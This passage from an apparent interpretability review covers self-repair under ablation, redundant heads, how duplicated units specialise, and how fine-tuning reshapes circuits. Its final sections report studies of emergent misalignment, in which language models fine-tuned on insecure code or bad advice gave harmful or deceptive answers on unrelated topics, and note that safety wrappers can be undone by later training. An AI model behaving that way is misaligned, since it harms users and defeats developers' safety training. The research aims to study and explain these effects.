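Other parts contribute little until something else fails. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found such parts in GPT-2 Small (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). They used the kind of name task that Merullo and colleagues later studied in a larger version of GPT-2. In their main example, John is the repeated name and the model must supply "Mary". Three name mover heads copy "Mary" to the output.

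Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these heads with its average over similar sentences containing other names. The model's margin, its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", fell by only 5%. They looked for heads that now affected the output directly and called the eight strongest *backup name movers*. Four closely resembled the original name movers, so at least half of the backups were not true duplicates. Of the other four, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first mention of John, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

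In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal and saw the margin fall from 2.57 to 2.29, or about 11%. The direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so their response helped preserve the answer.

Networks can learn to compensate without dropout. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 had learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which may have contributed in that model.

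McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt and measured how each later layer's contribution to the answer changed. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more. Late feed-forward layers, which often lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. At middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, where compensation followed the damage most closely, nearly all of it came from the feed-forward layers, mostly because they lowered the score less, and no other attention layer took over.

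Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads while several families of models processed ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's own contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. On average, the model partly compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head.

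Some of this repair is a side effect of normalisation, the step that rescales a model's activity to a standard size before computing the scores. Suppose a head contributes 1 point of a score of 10. Removing it leaves 9, but if the model's activity also shrinks by 5%, rescaling raises the score to 9/0.95, or about 9.5. This recovers about half of the loss without any other part changing its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restored around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

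They also found single neurons that counteract a head's effect and do so less when the head is removed. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3. The most important neurons varied between prompts. In one test, no neuron was in the top ten in more than 16% of cases.

### Spare parts and counterweights

A duplicate, a backup and an opposing neuron can all make a removed part look less important than it was. Suppose part A normally contributes 1 to an output, and part B comes later or works alongside it:

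| Arrangement | B's contribution with A present | B's contribution without A | Output: intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two full copies, with the output capped at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B is a backup that works only when A is silent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B is a counterweight that subtracts 0.7 × A | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ablating part A gives the same outputs whether part B is a second copy of A or a backup that takes over only when A is removed. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring what B contributes while A is still present.

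Ordinary ablation also can't show whether B switches on when A fails or responds to A in proportion all the time. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore tested intermediate states. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the strength λ of these neurons' signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (the value for the opposite verdict). They then fitted a line to the contribution of each later part:

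E(λ) = own + γλ

For example, with own = 1 and γ = −3, a part contributes −2 normally, 1 when the signal is absent and 4 when it is reversed. Comparing the intact and ablated models would make the part look like a backup that had just switched on, but it follows the same rule in all three cases. The contribution of a backup with a threshold would instead stay flat and then rise.

Of the 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52, which makes them counterweights. The lines also predicted contributions at signal strengths that Ahmad and colleagues left out of the fit, although another smooth curve might also predict them. They chose parts that raised or lowered the scores of words for truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention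 could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is a counterweight operating as usual. That probably explains many cases, but results from another model suggest that it doesn't explain all of them. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from earlier in the text) one at a time from Pythia-410M. Backup heads then contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped doing so.

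The researchers then cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. The suppressing heads suppressed less, as expected if they counterbalance the retrieval heads, but the selected backup heads did not compensate. The backups may respond to a signal that reaches them through other parts of the network.

A backup head may also have a normal function on other inputs. Rushing and Nanda found that some of GPT-2's backup name movers copy names in ordinary text, even when the model is undamaged. The backups also started copying names when they received the input that the main name movers normally get. Rushing and Nanda suggest that an earlier head may copy the name and signal that it has done so, which keeps later heads capable of copying inactive. If so, training need not have produced these heads as spares. They would have learned to copy names for other situations,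 and could do the same when the usual head fails. This remains speculative, and Rushing and Nanda note that some heads, including induction heads, do not seem to be repaired in this way.

McGrath and colleagues also conjecture that gradient descent sometimes damages parts of a network and so favours networks that can tolerate the damage. They did not test this.

### How redundancy misleads ablation

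When a network has two full copies of a part, a researcher who removes one part at a time will conclude that neither copy matters, because the function is lost only when both are removed. Attribution patching leads to the same mistake. The copies' contributions add up to 2 but the output is capped at 1, so a small change in either copy has no effect and both get a score of zero.

Testing parts in groups would catch this, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues reduce the search by starting from a set of heads already known to matter. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head, once with the known set present and once without it, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the set is absent. In the table, a backup's effect grows from 0 to 1, while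 an irrelevant part's effect stays at 0.

This method ranked a documented backup name mover above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depended on which heads were removed and not just on disturbing the model.

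The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. The ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, which covered four kinds of head, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues used the method to complete induction circuits in eight other models. The heads chosen this way did better than random heads in all eight models, but better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

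A circuit can also reproduce a model's normal behaviour and still omit redundant parts. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads, which included the backups, preserved 87% of the margin in the name task. But when they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, the largest difference they found between the two margins was 3.09, almost as much as the original margin of 3.56.

Singh and colleagues kept one head and removed the others in its layer. This test shows what each copy can do alone, which removing one head at a time had hidden. It is harder to apply in a large model, where removing everything else may also remove the inputs that a part needs.

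Redundancy can also hide reuse. Suppose head A copies both names and colours, and head B can copy only colours. Removing A harms the name task and leaves the colour task intact, so A appears to copy only names. If B is removed first, removing A harms both tasks.

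## How a new behaviour gets its own parts

A spare copy of a part could take on a new behaviour while the original keeps the old one, but the two first have to become different. Whether gradient descent separates them depends partly on whether the network has an easier way to remove the error.

Take a network with a single weight *w* whose input is always 1. It must output 1 in context A and 3 in context B, and both contexts are equally common. If the loss is ½(w − t)², where *t* is the target, the gradient is w − 1 in A and w − 3 in B. At w = 2 these are 1 and −1, so they cancel, and training stops with an average loss of 0.5. Giving the network more parts helps in some cases but not in others:

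| Network | Output | Where training ends | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight | w | w = 2 | 0.5 |
| One weight and an offset set by the context | w − b in A, w + b in B | w = 2, b = 1 | 0 |
| Two copies, both always active | u + v | u + v = 2 | 0.5 |
| Two copies, one active in each context | u in A, v in B | u = 1, v = 3 | 0 |

The offset keeps the shared weight and corrects its output, much as a task signal does in a recurrent network. Two copies of the weight that are always active don't become separate modules, because only their sum affects the output and both receive the same correction. If a gate activates a different copy in each context, each copy learns only from the errors in its own context, and the two become separate modules even if they start out identical.

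The network may also have to learn the gates. Suppose the output is g × u + (1 − g) × v, where u and v are the outputs of the two copies and each context has its own adjustable *g*. If u and v are equal, changing *g* does not change the output. If *g* is the same in both contexts, the two contexts' corrections to each copy cancel once the average output is right. Training therefore needs a small initial difference, which grows because specialisation and gating reinforce each other, as they did in the work of Sandbrink and colleagues.

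Suppose that u = 2.01 and v = 1.99, and that *g* is 0.49 in A and 0.51 in B. The copies alone then take about 4.3 time constants to remove half of the error, while an offset that starts at zero takes 0.7. If the network has both, the offset supplies over 99.8% of the correction and the copies hardly separate. The race argument applies again here, because the offset responds to the error at once, while the separation of the copies depends on the product of two small differences.

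An offset is not enough when the contexts need different slopes. Suppose the input is either 1 or 2, and the correct output equals the input in A and three times the input in B. A shared weight of 2 then gives an average loss of 1.25. The best offsets reduce this to 0.125, and the remaining error continues to push the copies apart.

### When a copied unit separates

A nonlinear unit can sometimes separate from its copy without a gate. Fukumizu and Amari studied networks with one hidden layer and one output in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (1999). In such a network, replacing a hidden unit that has outgoing weight *v* with two copies that have outgoing weights *pv* and (1 − *p*)*v* leaves the network's output unchanged for any number *p*.

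If *p* = ½, the copies receive identical gradients and stay identical. With other values of *p*, their incoming weights usually change at different speeds. However, if the smaller network's gradient was already zero, the larger network's gradient is zero for every *p*, because copying leaves all the errors unchanged and each gradient in the larger network is a multiple of one in the smaller network.

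Some of these points are saddle points, where some small changes lower the loss, and others are local minima, where none do. In one simulation, Fukumizu and Amari used a target that two hidden units could fit almost exactly. They trained a network with one hidden unit, duplicated that unit, gave each copy half the outgoing weight, and tried a million small random changes, all of which raised the loss. In another simulation, a network that started near such a point barely improved for about 50,000 passes through the data, then its error suddenly fell.

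Liu, Wu and Wang (2019), in *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures*, worked out when splitting a unit lowers the loss. Their test uses the *splitting matrix*:

S(θ) = average of Φ′ × ∇²σ

Here θ is the unit's incoming weights and σ is its output. Φ′ is the rate at which the loss changes with that output, and ∇²σ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the output curves as the weights change. If two half-strength copies move a small distance ε in opposite directions, the loss changes by about ½ε²λ, where λ measures S along that direction. The lowest possible λ is the smallest eigenvalue of S. If it is negative, splitting the unit lowers the loss.

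For a linear unit, S is zero because its output has no curvature, which is why the two copies that were always active could not improve on one. S can be negative for a unit whose output is a bump, e^(−(x−θ)²/2), which is highest where x = θ. Suppose its inputs are −1.5 and 1.5, and the target is 0.5 for both. The unit settles at θ = 0, where it outputs 0.32 for each input, because moving it either way raises one output and lowers the other. With squared error, Φ′ is 0.32 − 0.5 = −0.18 and the second derivative of the output with respect to θ is 0.41, so S is about −0.07 and the unit should split. Two half-height bumps centred at −1.3 and 1.3 give 0.5 for both inputs, and each copy responds mainly to one of them.

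If the target were 0.2, S would be about 0.05, and moving the copies apart would raise the loss. According to *Steepest Descent Neural Architecture Optimization* (2020), splitting can still help if one copy is allowed a negative weight. This agrees with Fukumizu and Amari's result, whose condition uses the same matrix up to a constant factor. When S is positive in every direction, the copies are at a local minimum if they share the outgoing weight in positive proportions, and at a saddle point if their outgoing weights have opposite signs. In the simulation with a million random changes, the target was a combination of one positive and one negative unit.

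### Growing a network on purpose

Liu and colleagues turned their test into a training method. They train a small network until it stops improving, split the units with the most negative eigenvalues, move the copies apart and resume training. They wait until then because an ordinary gradient step improves the loss in proportion to ε, while a split improves it only in proportion to ε². They also prove that no small split improves the loss more than a split into two equal copies.

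On a spoken keyword-recognition task, the method reached 95.4% accuracy with 283,000 weights, while an earlier network reached 94.9% with 414,000. On small colour photographs, grown networks were more accurate than pruned networks of similar size. However, networks with the same structure as the grown ones did as well or better when Liu and colleagues trained them from random weights. The method had evidently found good layer sizes, but these results give little reason to think that the final network needed the inherited weights. The theory also assumes smooth units. A ReLU has no curvature except at the point where it switches on, so applying the test to one requires a smooth approximation.

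Other methods copy parts without first checking whether a split will help. Net2Net, by Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, uses a trained network as the starting point for a larger one. It can copy a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, which makes the network larger without changing what it computes. *Differentiable Neural Architecture Search with Morphism-based Transformable Backbone Architectures* (2021) points out that preserving the function in this way makes little use of gradient information from earlier training. That information can indicate which units to copy and how to separate the copies.

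In a progressive network, the designer freezes the old units and adds new ones that can take their activity as input. Training on the new task can't damage the old behaviour, and the new units can build on features the network has already learned. However, later training can't improve the frozen features, an objection Liu and colleagues raise to growth methods that keep earlier units fixed.

A developer can also turn an ordinary feed-forward layer into a mixture of experts by copying it into every expert. If the routing weights of the selected experts add up to 1, the layer's output stays the same. At first the choice of expert does not affect the main loss, because all the experts give the same output. But a router with random weights sends them different tokens, so their gradients differ and they begin to separate, like the two gated copies in the first example. The resulting division between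 experts is not guaranteed to be useful.

Evolution can copy larger parts. *Duplication of modules facilitates the evolution of functional specialization* (Calabretta, Nolfi and colleagues, 2000) compared three kinds of controller for simulated robots: an undivided network, one with modules built in from the start, and one whose modules could duplicate during evolution. Both modular designs adapted faster and performed better than the undivided one. The duplicated modules became much more specialised than the built-in ones. Calabretta and colleagues suggest that once a module has adapted to its new role, its specialisation is hard to reverse.

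### Fine-tuning that strengthens a circuit

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller, narrower dataset. Most fine-tuning adds no units, so any new behaviour has to come from changing existing weights, whether or not the model already uses them.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for such changes in Llama-7B, an open language model. The task was to name the object in one box, given a list of seven objects, each in a box labelled with a letter. Two versions of the model that had been fine-tuned on arithmetic did better on this task than the original, although neither had been fine-tuned on it.

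In the original model, the researchers identified a circuit of 72 attention heads that works mainly by position. Some heads find the relevant object's position in the list, others pass this position on, and a final group uses it to fetch the object's name. When they copied the position heads' activity from a prompt whose answer was the third object, the model tended to name the third object in the current prompt.

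They then ran the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (original) | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, through small additions to the weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, with all weights trained | 82% | 72% |

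Random sets of heads scored close to zero. The original circuit therefore still worked after fine-tuning and became more accurate, but it no longer accounted for the model's full performance. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models separately, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72. The additional heads performed the same kinds of function as the original ones.

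The researchers copied activity from the models fine-tuned on arithmetic into the original model, while all the models processed the same prompt, to find out which step had improved. Copying the output of the heads that fetch the object's name raised the original model's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Copying the output of the heads that pass on the position also improved its accuracy. Fine-tuning must have left the format of these outputs largely unchanged, because the original model could use them directly.

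This is strong evidence of an improved shared mechanism, at least for this task. Fine-tuning may have given the additional 100 or so heads a new function, or it may have strengthened heads that already did the job weakly. The searches covered only attention heads and left the feed-forward layers intact, so they could not identify new parts there. Prakash and colleagues say that researchers will need to study more tasks and models to establish whether fine-tuning typically preserves a mechanism in this way.

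### A correction on top of an old behaviour

Fine-tuning can also keep the original computation and add a step that transforms its result. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call this added step a *wrapper* in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. If the original model computes *f*(x), the fine-tuned model computes *g*(*f*(x)), where *g* is a simple transformation.

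In one experiment, researchers built a transformer that counts how often one letter, say *a*, appears in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In the fine-tuning data, the number of *b*s always exceeded the number of *a*s by the same amount. If that amount is 2, the model can keep counting *a* and add 2. It will be right on a string with three *a*s and five *b*s, but on a string with three of each it will answer 5 instead of 3. Adding 2 is a wrapper around the old count. It works like the offset in the two-context example, and it fails when the relation between the old and new answers changes.

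Jain and colleagues also trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar and on simple children's stories. In these models, removing a few weights or units often restored the original behaviour. A linear readout could still recover the old answer from the model's activity when the model no longer gave it. Further fine-tuning on a few examples from the original data also brought the behaviour back. This suggests that training had not deleted the old computation, since the model would then have had to learn it again from the beginning.

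The experimental design makes wrappers likely. In the counting task, Jain and colleagues supplied a shortcut that the model could exploit by adding a constant. They also fine-tuned in small steps, which leave less opportunity to replace a computation, and they limit their claims to this kind of training. The results still show that a model can appear to have lost a behaviour while keeping almost all the parts that produced it. Jain and colleagues warn that further training for an unrelated purpose may remove a wrapper that a developer added for safety.

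### When narrow training has broad effects

In the two-context example, suppose *w* starts at 1 and training covers only context B. The weight moves to 3, which also changes the output in context A.

Something similar may happen in *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned language models to write computer code with security flaws, and the models then also gave some harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes this discovery as accidental. Turner and colleagues later produced the effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect occurs across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning adds only a single component to a weight matrix.

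When a model is trained to give bad answers to medical questions, the training data doesn't determine how far that behaviour should generalise. Suppose the tendency to give a bad answer is b + m × n, where *b* applies to every question, *n* applies only to medical ones, and *m* is the strength of the signal that a question is medical. Both *b* and *n* start at zero, and training on medical questions pushes the total to 1. If m = 1, the general and medical parts each supply half. If m = ½, the general part supplies 0.8, because it receives larger corrections. In either case the model also gives bad answers outside medicine. Adding ordinary questions with good answers would force *b* back to zero, and the medical part would then have to supply the whole total.

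Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared a general solution with one confined to the training topic. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), measures of efficiency and stability showed that the general solution was much easier to achieve. This fits the example, in which training changes the general weight faster than one that depends on a weak signal of the topic.

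Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and compared runs with similar training loss. None was clearly less misaligned on general questions. In most of their experiments, broad misalignment increased as the model fitted the narrow data better. But the search for narrower solutions used one model and one dataset and varied only the step sizes, so other training methods could still find one.

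Another of their results suggests that some of the effect may come from forgetting. They fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Training on the upvoted answers more likely weakened some of the model's earlier safety training, as Jain and colleagues' account of wrappers would suggest, than spread a harmful behaviour from the data.

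### How far the change spreads

Li and colleagues tested whether the effect spreads evenly. For each of 822 user prompts, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. Another language model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 for harmless to 100 for clearly evil. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, answers to more distant prompts tended to be less harmful, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and score. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

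The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well one could predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers showed the same tendency. For the three advice datasets, but not for the insecure code, prompts that allowed a freer choice of answer also tended to be closer to the training data, which could explain part of the relationship.

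The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that returned the same advice, and insecure code as answers to requests for advice. These changes reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. If the models had simply learned to be harmful from the content, changing the format should not have had such a large effect.

Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues had found that different datasets changed a model's activity in much the same direction, which would suggest a shared part behind all misaligned behaviour. Li and colleagues found that this holds for only some datasets:

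| Model | Fine-tuning datasets compared | Average similarity of the directions (1 = same, 0 = unrelated) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

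Some of the difference may be between code and ordinary prose rather than between kinds of misalignment, since models fine-tuned on insecure code also tend to give more code-like answers. Removing directions from a model gives stronger evidence. In the Olmo model fine-tuned on medical advice, 4.5% of answers were misaligned. Removing the direction found in that model reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. The two models therefore can't have depended on one common direction that does the same thing in both.

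Some researchers explain emergent misalignment by saying that the model adopts an evil persona, a character it learned to imitate from its original training text. Li and colleagues object that models instructed to act evil do not show the same dependence on distance. Their average correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned models. But the instructed models differed widely, with a correlation of +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, where the fine-tuned model's correlation was −0.65. Fine-tuning could also activate a persona more strongly on prompts that resemble the training data. The results count against a complete and uniform change of character, but not against every explanation that involves personas.

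The measurements are uncertain. Scores from Li and colleagues' automated judge correlated only moderately with human scores, at about 0.6. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that misalignment rates change substantially when another judge or threshold is used to score the same answers, and that the usual test doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. It also argues that nobody can yet test the competing explanations against each other, because their supporters used different models, data and training.

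### What decides the kind of change

Training is most likely to adjust a shared part when nothing in the new data requires its old behaviour, as with context B on its own, or when the same adjustment helps in both situations, as with the heads that fetch an object's name in Prakash and colleagues' models. The behaviour in emergent misalignment is consistent with an adjustment to something shared, but the experiments do not identify a part that performs the same function in the narrow task and in the unrelated answers.

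A correction is more likely when the old computation is still useful, the network can detect the new situation, and a simple transformation of the old answer is enough to produce the new one. The fine-tuned counter met these conditions artificially, because every training example differed from the old task by the same amount.

A new part forms only if the old and new situations require computations that a simple correction can't reconcile, and some units receive different gradients from the rest. The gradients can differ because of a gate, different data, random starting weights or the curvature of the units. The evidence for this comes mainly from small networks and from methods that add parts deliberately. One could test it in a language model by fine-tuning on a mixture of an old task and a new one that no simple correction can convert into the other, then removing the units that changed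 most. If the model then failed at the new task but could still do the old one, and those units had done little before fine-tuning, it would have built a new part.
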